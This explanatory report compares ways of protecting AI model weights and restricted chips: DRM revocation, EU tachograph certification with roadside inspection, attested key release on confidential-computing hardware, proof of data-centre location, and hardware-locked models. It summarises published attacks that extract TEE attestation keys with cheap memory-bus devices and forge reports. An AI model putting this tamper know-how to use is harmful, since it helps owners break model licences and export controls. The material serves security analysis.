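Revocation is faster than replacing hardware, but it depends on many companies and on the devices. Microsoft released a new revocation list with version 4.8 of its server software in 2026, according to Fora Soft (2026). It stopped updating the old list because some trusted execution environments (TEEs) have too little memory for a longer one. Servers on older software still issue licences, but they will miss every later revocation. Samsung's televisions cannot make up for this, because the PlayReady software is fixed in each model year's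 firmware.

Revocation can also cut off honest owners, because attackers often expose a key or a flaw that many devices share. The licensor cannot tell from a shared key which owner is using it dishonestly, so it must either revoke the key for every owner of that model or let the attacker continue. A patched server can now recognise PlayReady devices that lack the fix for one known weakness. Blocking those devices could stop playback on older televisions, which gives every service a commercial reason to leave the weakness open. Fora Soft advises services to test how many of these televisions would lose playback before blocking them.

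Widevine softens the effect of revocation by handling individual devices separately from whole series. In March 2023 it announced that it would revoke or downgrade device series once a month while continuing to revoke individual devices daily, according to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*. After a downgrade, an owner might lose 4K playback but still be able to watch the film. Because each device has its own key, Widevine can revoke one device without revoking the rest of its series, provided that the attack exposes only that device's key.

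Honest owners can lose service even without a revocation. In 2019, Netflix stopped working on some older Roku, Samsung and Vizio devices because it had dropped an earlier Microsoft DRM system (The Verge, *Netflix ditching old roku devices because of drm*, 2019). Owners could not upgrade these devices to PlayReady, the newer system, so they could regain service only by buying another device.

A revocation list cannot stop a device that stays offline and already has everything it needs. A streaming player must request a licence for each new film, so the server can refuse. But a film that the owner has downloaded with its licence will play without the server. An expiry date on the licence limits this if the owner cannot turn back the device's clock. Proposals for AI chips use expiring licences for the same reason. Expiry again burdens honest owners, whose devices also stop working if they are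 offline for long enough.

### From films to model weights

Revocation cannot recover leaked weights or a copied film. The developer could stop sending keys to the hospital's server, but the hospital could still run the stolen copy on another machine.

Models are easier to protect than films in one respect. A viewer has to see the film, so every DRM system must eventually turn it into a picture that a camera can record. The hospital needs only the model's answers, so the weights can stay inside the shielded hardware. Training an imitation model on those answers takes far more effort than recording a screen.

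Revocation protects a film service because the service keeps adding films. A pirate whose access is revoked keeps the old films already copied but loses new releases. A model developer has fewer and larger secrets, and one successful extraction may expose most of what the customer was paying for. The developer can still withhold later versions, updates and any service it hosts itself. How much this deters the hospital depends on how quickly the stolen version loses its value. If the developer is worried about misuse, a newer model does not make the old copy harmless.

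Like GlobalPlatform's TEE profile, the typical-consumer standard might suit the phone app, but not a hospital or a data-centre operator. Account suspension transfers better, because a developer could end a hospital's contract just as Amazon could suspend an account after detecting a leaked certificate. But the developer would first have to find out that the controls had been broken.

Revocation is even less effective against a restricted AI chip than against a television. A television whose key has leaked still needs a licence to play the next film, but a chip can keep computing without its maker once the owner has removed the licence check. A revocation list would therefore matter only if the owner wanted repairs, new software or more chips.

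## Certification backed by inspection in tachographs, cash registers and meters

Revocation has no effect on a device that needs nothing more from its maker, but inspectors can still check it. For devices whose owners gain money by falsifying the records, some governments require certified hardware and send officials to check it in use. A long-running example is the EU's regime for tachographs, the recorders in lorries and buses that log how long each driver has been at the wheel.

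A tachograph produces evidence that the authorities use to enforce limits on driving time, but it does not stop a tired driver from continuing to drive. It mainly has to protect the integrity of its records, which makes it more like the restricted AI chip than the hospital's encrypted model.

### What the tachograph records and why hauliers tamper

Drivers in the EU may drive for up to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, and for no more than 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). They must take a 45-minute break after at most four and a half hours of driving.

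In a lorry's tachograph, a motion sensor at the gearbox sends movement data to a vehicle unit, which has its own clock and memory. Each driver inserts a personal smart card. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the tachograph records speed, distance, time, the driver's identity and activity, and the vehicle's position at certain points. It also logs "events", abnormalities that may result from attempted fraud.

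A haulier whose drivers exceed the limits can deliver sooner and with fewer drivers. The European Commission (2011) called this an undue competitive advantage. It estimated that about 45,000 vehicles were in breach of tachograph rules at any time, and that the resulting fatigue added close to €2.8 billion to the cost of accidents. The estimates include breaches that involve no tampering, and they predate the current devices.

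The haulier can attack the vehicle unit or falsify the data it receives. An intact unit will securely store and sign a false speed. A driver can also borrow a colleague's card, which requires no technical attack.

### What the certificate covers

A tachograph needs a security certificate before a member state can approve it for sale. Annex IC of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires Common Criteria certification for the vehicle unit, the motion sensor, the cards and any external satellite receiver.

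The protection profiles for the vehicle unit (BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2021)) and the motion sensor (BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2017)) both require EAL4 with more detailed design testing and AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of resistance to attack. From the start, certification was meant to be combined with inspection. The EU's 2002 model security target for first-generation units listed regular and random checks by law enforcement among the measures on which the product's security depended.

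Testing continues after approval. Manufacturers must look for vulnerabilities at least every two years, and the certification body checks that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit known ones. This check is much less demanding than AVA_VAN.5, but it addresses the most common risk, which is a haulier following a published method.

In 2026, the regime had to deal with flaws in certified products. Continental and Stoneridge, which effectively supply the whole European market according to IRU (2026), an international federation of road hauliers, both had to correct vulnerabilities in their latest devices. *Mandatory security software updates*, a list kept by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, makes the updates compulsory from 15 July for Continental's unit and from 1 September for Stoneridge's. The list gives version numbers but does not describe the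 flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort an attack would have taken. BSI's *Digital Tachograph DTCO 1381, Release 4.1b* (2025) certifies Continental's corrected version at AVA_VAN.5, the level that the protection profile already required of the version it replaces.

Hauliers have little reason to install an update that makes cheating harder, particularly if they have to pay for it. According to trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*, Stoneridge covers the cost, while Continental requires a paid voucher. The EU does not rely on hauliers to volunteer, because workshops install the update at the next periodic inspection. But a unit that passed its inspection just before the July date could run the vulnerable software until the summer of 2028.

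### Seals, workshops and roadside checks

Only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. They seal every connection that someone might tamper with, including the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox, and put their own mark on each seal. The Commission keeps a register of these marks. If a mechanic has to break a seal to make a vehicle repair, a written explanation must stay in the vehicle, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

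Approved workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years, checking the seals and looking for manipulation devices. Between inspections, officials check lorries at the roadside and records at company premises. The workshops are a possible weak point, because they hold the cards that can recalibrate a unit and the haulier is their customer. The tachograph therefore records which workshop did each calibration.

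Each country sets its own penalties. In Italy, a driver can be fined between €868 and €3,481 for tachograph violations, and deliberate interference can carry a prison sentence of up to five years, according to trans.info. The haulier may have more to lose than the driver, because under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/403* (2016), serious infringements can lead to a company losing its "good repute", one of four conditions for operating as a haulier in the EU.

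### What the second generation changed

The second-generation device, or smart tachograph, made false movement data harder to hide. It checks the motion sensor against satellite positions, which reveals a conflict if the sensor shows the lorry as parked while its position changes. The device's second version, compulsory in newly registered vehicles since 21 August 2023, also records border crossings and where the lorry loads and unloads.

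Satellite signals can be forged. In its own product announcement, the manufacturer Continental (2025) says that its updated unit was the first industrial product to use authenticated signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite system.

The other main change helps inspectors choose which lorries to stop. Roadside equipment can query a smart tachograph as the lorry passes and read, for instance, the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption and the dates of the last two calibrations. The European Parliament and Council did not allow automatic fines based on this data, so an officer has to stop the vehicle and confirm any suspicion. The authorities must delete the data within three hours unless it indicates manipulation or misuse.

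### What the enforcement figures show

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives EU totals for two-year periods. A "working day" here is one day of one driver's records.

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 108.9 million | 111.7 million |
| Share of all working days | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
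| Offences per 100 days checked | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Share of offences involving the recording equipment | 9% | 12% |
| Officers trained to analyse digital tachographs | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Sets of analysis equipment | 13,031 | 8,336 |

Offences involving the recording equipment totalled roughly 360,000 in the later period. That is an upper limit for detected manipulation, because the Commission counts faulty and misused devices in the same category. The figures do not measure how common tampering is, since inspectors often choose vehicles they suspect. The increase from 9% to 12% could reflect more cheating or better targeting. The figures end before the second version of the smart tachograph became compulsory, so they cannot show whether it reduced fraud.

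Stored records let inspectors check weeks of a driver's past activity. Roadside officers checked an average of about 19 days of records per driver, and inspectors at company premises checked about 67. Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 days at company premises, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. If the records were unreliable, a roadside officer could judge little more than what was happening at the moment of the stop.

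Enforcement varies widely between EU countries, even though they all require the same certified device. EU law requires each country to check at least 3% of working days, but Malta checked 0.5% and Ireland 0.7%, while Romania checked 21.3%.

### Cash registers, smart meters and vehicle emissions

Germany applies a similar approach to shops and restaurants, whose owners can evade tax by deleting sales from an electronic till. Since 2020, the law has required such tills to contain a security module certified by BSI. The module signs each transaction and gives it a sequence number, so a deleted sale leaves a gap.

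The module cannot record a sale that nobody enters, so the tax authorities also rely on other measures. Shops must give customers a receipt, and an official can make a purchase and later look for it in the records. Officials may enter business premises unannounced during working hours, and since 2025 businesses have had to report their tills to the tax office. A business that uses a till without the module risks a fine of up to €25,000.

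Germany's smart-meter gateway connects a household's electricity meter to outside companies and protects both the household's data and the integrity of the readings. BSI's protection profile requires AVA_VAN.5 but assumes that the gateway is in a non-public part of the customer's premises with basic physical protection. The customer, who might gain from a false reading, controls that place. However, a metering company usually owns and maintains the equipment, knows where it is and has a legal right to enter the premises. Its staff can find a broken seal, or a cable that bypasses the meter without the gateway detecting it.

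| | What the certificate provides | What inspection provides |
|---|---|---|
| Tachograph | Records that are hard to alter, and a log of suspicious events | Evidence that the sensor is correctly fitted and the right driver's card is in use |
| German till | Signed sales that nobody can delete unnoticed | Evidence that staff enter every sale |
| German smart-meter gateway | Protected readings and communication | Evidence that all the electricity passes through the meter |

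The EU's Euro 7 vehicle rules, adopted in 2024, place more of the duty on manufacturers, who must protect emission controls and odometers against tampering, including by the vehicle's owner. Periodic tests and roadside inspections can catch only some of the tampering that gets past these protections. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), in a briefing on proposed changes to vehicle testing, notes that inspections detect only some of the unsafe vehicles on the road and that some vehicles are not subject to testing.

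### Does certification need detection and punishment?

These regimes suggest a general argument, that certifying a device deters its owner only if someone is likely to detect tampering and punish it. In its simplest form, an owner who cares only about money will tamper when

G > C + p · F.

Here G is the gain from tampering, C its cost, p the probability of being caught and F the resulting loss. Certification raises C. It can also raise p, because inspectors can find evidence of tampering in seals and event logs.

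The argument first assumes that certification alone cannot make C high enough. Suppose a haulier could gain €10,000 a year by tampering and someone sells a ready-made device for €1,000. The haulier pays the same price however many months of laboratory work went into the device. EU law bans the sale of such devices, which may keep the price up but cannot raise it to the cost of developing the first one. A particular well-designed product might never suffer a class break, but the 2026 updates show that an AVA_VAN.5 requirement does not guarantee this.

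Inspecting devices after certification is based on the assumption that a certificate cannot show what happens to a device after sale. A laboratory examines samples, while an inspector can examine the tachograph installed in a particular lorry and its connection to the gearbox. Remote attestation can provide some of the missing evidence, but it does not show whether the device is receiving true information from its surroundings.

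Finally, the punishment has to outweigh the gain. If inspectors caught 20% of offenders each year, F would have to exceed €45,000 to deter the haulier in the example. A fine at the top of Italy's range would be far too small even if every offender were caught, but losing the right to operate might be enough. The calculation leaves out honesty and reputation, which restrain many owners, and owners may misjudge their chances of being caught.

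Payment cards show that certification does not always need to be backed by physical inspection. Banks issue cards to millions of people and never inspect them, but they can detect misuse by watching for unusual transactions and can cancel a card as a sanction. Certification still needs some means of detection, and physical inspection becomes necessary when a device can operate without contacting anyone.

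Certification backed by inspection works less well for protecting secrets. A tax office that finds a manipulated till can estimate the missing sales and demand payment, but a developer that finds a breach in the hospital's server cannot retrieve the model weights. Inspection can still deter the hospital, but the device has to provide more of the protection.

### Where inspection is possible

Inspectors need to know where a device is and which devices should be there, and they need the legal right to enter. Lorries meet these conditions even though they move around, because they have number plates, use public roads where officers can stop them, and belong to companies with registered premises. Inspection also requires staff and equipment, as the countries that missed the 3% minimum show.

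A data centre with thousands of registered AI chips can meet all three conditions. It has a fixed address, the manufacturer can list the chips by serial number, and a law or licence can give inspectors access. Inspectors could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator had tampered with 50 out of 1,000 chips, a sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator had tampered with only ten, the sample would have to be about 260 for the same chance.

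The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise any tampered chip they examine, which depends on seals, logs or other evidence built into the hardware. It also assumes that the operator cannot swap chips before the visit, so inspectors have to compare serial numbers with the register and account for missing chips. To inspect exported chips, they would also need permission to work in another country.

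The hospital is easy to find, but a contractual right of inspection does not give the model's developer the powers of a public authority. If the hospital refuses entry, the developer can only stop supplying new models or go to court.

The phone app's developer has no register of which phones hold a copy of the model and no right to enter anyone's home. It could refuse service to phones that fail attestation, but this affects only people who still want the service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to a home computer is even harder to inspect. An altered model is an ordinary file with no seal or serial number, and its owner can move it to another machine within minutes.

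## Running encrypted models on attested hardware, and whom that requires one to trust

A developer that has no right to enter the hospital's server room can withhold the model's decryption key until the server passes remote attestation. This arrangement, called attested key release, requires the developer to trust several other companies and, when the hospital owns the building, the hospital itself.

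On servers, the shielded part is usually a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system and its programs running inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory and deny access to it to the hypervisor, the software an administrator uses to manage virtual machines. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

### From encrypted file to running model

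On the hospital's server, the process has seven steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital. The key stays in a key service that the developer runs elsewhere.
2. The developer prepares the software that will run the model and adds its digital fingerprint to a list of approved values.
3. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine with that software. The processor measures the firmware, the operating system and the start-up settings, and stores the results where the hospital cannot overwrite them.
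4. The virtual machine requests a report, and the server signs the measurements with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for.
5. A verifier, which the developer runs or trusts, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values.
6. If they match, the key service sends the model's key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE, answers the hospital's questions and enforces the licence.

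The hospital could try to reuse an old report, so the key service sends a fresh random number and expects the new report to contain it. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel's reports have a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with data such as this number. The same field can tie the report to a newly created public key, which the service then uses to encrypt the model's key.

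Microsoft recommends treating the key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A lease could also enforce the hospital's licence for 1,000 queries. Suppose the service releases the key for 100 queries at a time and immediately deducts them from the hospital's balance. The software keeps its count in protected memory and erases the key after the hundredth query. An administrator who restarts the virtual machine from a backup needs a new lease, which deducts another 100 queries, so restoring the backup provides no extra queries. However, an honest hospital loses the rest of a lease in a power cut and cannot restart the model while the network is down.

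### Servers with a GPU

A large model runs mostly on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, which the main processor's TEE does not automatically cover. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs therefore have their own confidential mode and attestation. Trust in the GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine, so the developer has to approve both chips and trust both manufacturers. The GPU's driver could also expose the weights.

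Microsoft presents attested release on customers' premises as a design pattern and names no developer or customer that uses it.

### Small devices and the measured cost

Phones and small devices more often use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor between an ordinary operating system and a protected one. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a TrustZone system built on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for uses such as robotics. Before the customer receives the device, the model's distributor burns a secret key into fuses that only the protected operating system can read. The device can then decrypt the model without a network connection.

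To avoid rewriting each model for TrustZone, the team compiled it to WebAssembly, a portable format that runs on many kinds of machine. They then measured how long a small image-recognition model took to process one picture:

| Where the model ran | Mean time (microseconds) | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, native code | 201 | – |
| Ordinary system, WebAssembly | 387 | 1.9 times |
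| TrustZone, WebAssembly | 408 | 2.0 times |

Most of the slowdown came from WebAssembly, and moving the WebAssembly version into TrustZone added less than 6%. Similarly, in a general set of calculations, native code ran about 3% slower inside TrustZone than outside it. Inside TrustZone, WebAssembly ran 22% slower than native code. The timings exclude decrypting the model, which takes longer for larger files.

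These figures do not apply to the hospital's server. The prototype did not support GPUs or multithreading. A native version of the image model, at about 15 megabytes, was already too large for the protected system to load.

The design also requires the distributor to prepare the device before delivery, which the phone app's developer cannot do on phones that other companies have already sold. An earlier system, WaTZ, released keys to TrustZone by remote attestation instead. Vandenberghe and colleagues decided against this because some devices must start without an internet connection. Their device needs no verifier, but nobody can withhold the key from it after a flaw becomes known.

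### The premises behind a valid report

The argument for attested key release has five premises:

1. The key that signs the reports is secret.
2. The approved code enforces the usage rule.
3. The TEE's isolation holds against whoever possesses the machine.
4. The verifier knows which keys, processors and software versions it should no longer trust.
5. The manufacturer and whoever signs its updates are honest, and nobody compels them to act otherwise.

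If all five premises are true, but not otherwise, a valid report means that the hospital can use the model only as the licence permits. If each premise had an independent 95% chance of holding for as long as the model is valuable, the chance of all five holding would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In practice the premises are not independent, because a failure of isolation can also expose the signing key.

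### The secrecy of the signing key

An outsider could steal a signing key from the manufacturer or extract it from a machine. In Intel's design, as Rezabek and colleagues describe it, two small protected programs handle the keys. One creates the key that signs the reports. The other derives a key from secrets in the processor and uses it to certify the signing key. Intel's certification service certifies the derived key.

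The signing key is therefore data that a program uses inside a TEE, and its secrecy depends on the same isolation that protects the weights. Giving each server its own key limits the damage from a stolen key only if the developer checks which server it is dealing with. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept a forged report signed with a key stolen from any such processor.

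Intel's reports also include an identifier unique to the processor, which the developer can use to accept reports only from the server that the hospital registered. This would stop someone with a key from another machine, but it would not prevent the hospital from extracting the key of its own registered server.

### What the approved code does

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is secure. If the approved software writes parts of its memory to a diagnostic file, every copy will attest correctly and leak in the same way. The developer therefore has to examine everything inside the TEE, including the operating system and drivers that other companies wrote.

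Rezabek and colleagues note that on some cloud platforms, the provider adds its own software layer between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. An outsider can rebuild this layer and compare fingerprints only if the provider publishes the source code, which Microsoft's Azure at first did not do.

Microsoft separates trust in the running system from trust in the components it loads, since an approved system can still load a tampered component. An old version of the model developer's own software may be a greater risk to the developer. Every security update changes the fingerprint, so the developer has to approve each new version and remove the old one from the approved list. If the developer is slow to approve an update, the hospital must either run outdated software or lose access to the model. If the developer forgets to remove a version with a known flaw, the hospital can reinstall that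 version.

The hospital takes a risk too, because it feeds patient data to a program it cannot observe running. Attestation can serve both sides, since the hospital can review the source code and check that the measured program matches it. The hospital can also block all network traffic except requests to the key service. It cannot use a debugging tool that reads the program's memory, because the tool would also reveal the weights.

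### Isolation against whoever has the machine

Three studies published in 2025 examined devices that sit between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Intel acknowledges that both could attack the keys that sign attestation reports for SGX, its older TEE. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the work to DDR5, the newer generation.

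The equipment for these attacks costs less than $1,000, according to Rezabek and colleagues, and would count as standard under ENISA's smart-card scoring. That price does not include the researchers' skill and time.

The TEE.fail attack affected both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers could extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code is designed not to leak secrets through timing and the machine had an additional memory protection switched on. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine.

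With an extracted report-signing key, the hospital could present a valid-looking report to the key service, receive the model's key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

*Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a company that runs cryptocurrency-trading services in TEEs, points out that an attacker needs only a small number of secret bits to undermine the whole system. The size of the model therefore does not help the developer, even though copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of protected memory might be impractically slow.

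#### The replies of Intel and AMD

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to another group whose method required access to the motherboard. Intel left unchanged its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the same day as AMD's reply to the DDR5 study.

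Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext under the same key. The encryption protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, but much less against someone who can watch it change. A technical paper by Intel (2026) sets out the limits of the encryption's two protection modes, the stronger of which stores a short check value with each block of memory.

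| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack, basic mode | Against physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Preventing changes to data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Preventing the return of old data | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters for the query limit because an owner who could put old data back into memory might be able to reset the count, even if the weights stayed secret.

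Software can make the encrypted data less predictable by mixing in random values. Intel notes that doing this once is not enough and that varying the values at every write takes extra storage. TEE.fail also recommends software countermeasures but says they would probably be expensive. A developer could add them to its own software, but only Intel can change the programs that hold Intel's signing keys.

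The manufacturers' position is consistent, and Intel says that in 2021 it described the limits of its memory encryption. That position suits a cloud service, where the customer mainly fears the provider's software and a guarded building keeps strangers away from the hardware. On the hospital's own server, it leaves out the most important attacker. A security certificate that assumes a locked room has the same gap.

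#### Hardware changes in 2026

It is unclear whether new hardware fully protects against physical attacks. Intel still promises only partial secrecy against them in its technical paper, revised in April 2026. The trade publication StorageReview lists "physical and side-channel attack mitigations" among the new features of AMD's Venice server processors, but that phrase does not establish that the processors resist a device on the memory bus. The same list includes FIPS 140-3 certification at Level 1, which requires neither tamper evidence nor tamper response.

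#### Attacks without physical access

Isolation has also failed against people who control only the software. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 study in which a malicious host could read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD lists firmware updates for a flaw that let an administrator alter how some processors route certain memory accesses.

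Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from how a confidential virtual machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel leaves the remedy to the software inside the TEE, which should avoid memory access patterns that depend on secrets. Most neural networks read their weights in an order that does not depend on the weights' values, so this kind of leak is probably a greater danger to patients' data than to the model.

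The manufacturers normally try to fix flaws that a remote administrator can exploit, because their products are meant to withstand such attacks. They can choose whether to fix flaws that only a physical attack can exploit.

### Whether the verifier hears about a break

AMD did fix one vulnerability that required physical access to exploit, although it was out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw, which let an attacker run unauthorised code on the part of the processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD released fixes for several processor families in December 2025. For each fixed version, it lists a marker that appears in the platform's information, so a verifier can require the fix before approving the release of a key.

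No repaired version exists that the verifier could require as protection against the memory-bus attacks, so it must either accept the affected processors or reject them all. The DDR5 attack affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, so a developer who rejects affected processors might have to turn away a customer whose server is nearly new.

A verifier also cannot reject a stolen key that nobody has reported. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is weak reassurance about owners, since a hospital that attacked its own server would have no reason to report the attack, and the developer might see only normal requests for keys.

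News of a break does not reach an offline device. Microsoft advises that such a device postpone risky operations or check its approval again if its hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. The length of the lease also limits the exposure, so a six-month lease could leave a known flaw open for up to six months.

### The manufacturer and the update signer

Rezabek and colleagues treat the processor company as a single root of trust. They do not try to defend against a backdoor in the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that the company can update. They call this a common assumption in research on TEEs.

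Anyone who controlled the company's signing keys could certify a processor that does not exist or sign an update that exposes protected memory. That could be a dishonest employee, an intruder, or a government with legal power over the company. The verifier could not detect the deception from the signatures, because they would be genuine.

For most hospitals this risk is remote, since a hospital cannot order Intel to sign anything. It is more serious if the customer is a state or an operator with state support. Using more suppliers does not necessarily reduce the risk, because on a server with a GPU, either the processor's maker or the GPU's maker could expose the weights without the other's help.

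In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach discuss two ways to change this dependence. The first, which they call a direction for further research, is to generate the root key from tiny physical differences between chips and make the hardware and software open to verification, so that less depends on any single company. The second is to have one company control the hardware, its installation and the software, as Apple does in its own data centres. This reduces the number of companies involved, but they note that outsiders cannot independently verify Apple's hardware.

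In the TrustZone prototype, the model's distributor itself signs the protected software, so it does not have to trust another company's software updates. The distributor still relies on the chip's maker.

### Tying a report to a building

An attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or, in Flashbots' example, a garage. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach propose to address this with Proof of Cloud, a cryptographic proof that the server belongs to an identifiable data-centre company. The verifier then knows which company is responsible for keeping attackers away, but the server is no harder to open.

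#### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed one version, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses the server's trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records what software the machine loads when it starts. The data-centre company certifies the TPMs in its buildings.

The verifier requests two reports, one from the confidential virtual machine and one from the TPM. Some of their measurements overlap, so the verifier can compare them. The virtual machine's report can also include a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key, which links the two reports.

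DCEA is meant to stop an operator from running the model on a machine under its own control while forwarding requests meant for the TPM to an honest server in a data centre. In such an attack, the operator's virtual machine would point to the wrong TPM key. If a customer rents a whole server and controls the software beneath the virtual machine, the TPM allows its signing key to be used only after the server has started with approved software. Fresh random numbers prevent the operator from reusing old responses, and time limits can reveal forwarding over a long distance.

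Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX. They also proved formally that DCEA gives the same guarantees as an ideal TEE that can attest to its location, even when the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that the data-centre company does not physically tamper with its servers. They justify this assumption on economic grounds, arguing that a company caught tampering would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

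#### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. Each server generates an identifier when it first starts, and the data-centre company signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to a named owner. The identifier also appears in the server's attestation reports, so a verifier can check that it matches the one in the signed statement and learn who owns the machine.

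Intel engineers set out the format in a July draft, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. They caution that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. The format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses a different period. Resetting a server to its factory state gives it a new identifier, which makes its old endorsements useless.

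| | DCEA | POE |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of who runs the machine | A certificate for the TPM, and matching measurements | A signed statement about the server's identifier |
| Checks the software beneath the virtual machine | Yes, on a rented whole server | No |
| Work for the data-centre company | Giving customers access to the TPM and to measured start-up | Keeping an accurate inventory and signing a statement for each server |
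| State of development | Prototype | Draft format with open-source tools |

Neither method tracks the server continuously. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building. Until the endorsement expires or the company updates its records, the machine would still produce valid proofs from its new location. With a five-year endorsement, this period could cover most of the time the model is valuable.

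### Tenants and owners

Proof of Cloud brings in a third party that has little to gain from an attack. Whether this helps the developer depends on who owns the building that houses the hardware.

| Where the model runs | Who can open the server | Does Proof of Cloud help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's server, which the hospital rents | The cloud company | Yes, if the developer trusts that company |
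| The hospital's server in an independent data centre | The data centre's staff, and anyone they admit | Yes, if they keep the hospital's engineers away from it |
| The hospital's own building | The hospital | No |
| A cloud company's server, running a model that the company itself has licensed | The cloud company | No |

For a server in the hospital's own building, an accurate ownership endorsement would name the hospital, which is the party the developer wants to restrict. The developer could accept only servers owned by approved data-centre companies, but that would rule out the arrangement the customer asked for.

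The economic argument for trusting a cloud company is also weaker for the hospital. A cloud company with thousands of customers would risk its whole business by stealing one developer's weights, whereas a hospital might lose a contract and some of its reputation, and could gain unlimited use of an expensive model. Many hospitals would still refuse to cheat, but a developer who relies on that is trusting the customer, which it could have done without attestation.

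Flashbots argues that the lack of proof of location matters little for ordinary cloud services, because customers have contracts with the provider and can go to court. It sees a greater need for such proof where several parties share a machine without trusting one another. One of its examples is a group of health institutes that train a proprietary model on patient data and have to keep it in a particular country. An independent data centre in that country could suit all of them.

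A single hospital could restore the missing third party by moving its server to an independent data centre. But it would lose some of the benefits of owning the server, such as keeping patient data in the building and staying operational during a network failure. The developer and the hospital would also have to agree on who may repair the machine, since an engineer with unsupervised access could attack it.

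If the server stays in the hospital, attested key release still protects the weights against other attackers. Someone who steals the disk gets only encrypted weights, and an intruder or administrator without physical access has to find a flaw in the TEE or the approved software. The hospital's management may value this protection because it makes a leak by a single employee less likely. Management could still authorise an attack on the hardware. A developer that cannot accept that risk must either use a machine that resists physical tampering by its owner, such as one that erases the keys when its case is opened, or keep its most valuable models off the hospital's premises.

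## Usage controls built into the model's weights

Once the hospital extracts the decrypted weights from its server, attestation no longer affects how it uses them. Researchers have therefore tried to build the control into the weights, so that every copy includes it. One approach is a lock, which makes the model nearly useless to anyone without a key or an approved device. Another is a tamper-resistant safeguard, which leaves an open-weight model usable by everyone but is meant to keep it refusing dangerous requests even after someone retrains it.

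The owner can change any of the model's weights, so the strength of these controls depends largely on how much retraining, or fine-tuning, it takes to undo them. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights using new examples. Researchers measure it in steps, where each step is one update to the weights after a batch of examples, or in epochs, where each epoch is one pass through the training data.

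### Locks that depend on the hardware

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested ways to make a model work on some chips and fail on others. Their soft locks use differences in how chips handle numbers. Some chips save time by skipping weights that are zero, and others by storing numbers in fewer bits. The developer trains the model to do well in an approved configuration *a* and badly in an unapproved configuration *u* by minimising

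L(f_a(x), y) + λ · (ε − L(f_u(x), y))².

L measures the error in the model's answer to an input x whose correct answer is y. The first term pushes the error down in the approved configuration. The second pushes it towards a high target, ε, in the unapproved one, and λ balances the two terms. The team set ε to 5, well above the error of about 2.3 that comes from guessing at random among ten classes.

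Many of the tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 is an image-recognition model, and BERT is a language model.

| Model and task | Unapproved configuration | Accuracy when approved | Accuracy when unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Half the weights set to zero | 94% | 10% |
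| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Half the weights set to zero | 78% | 1% |
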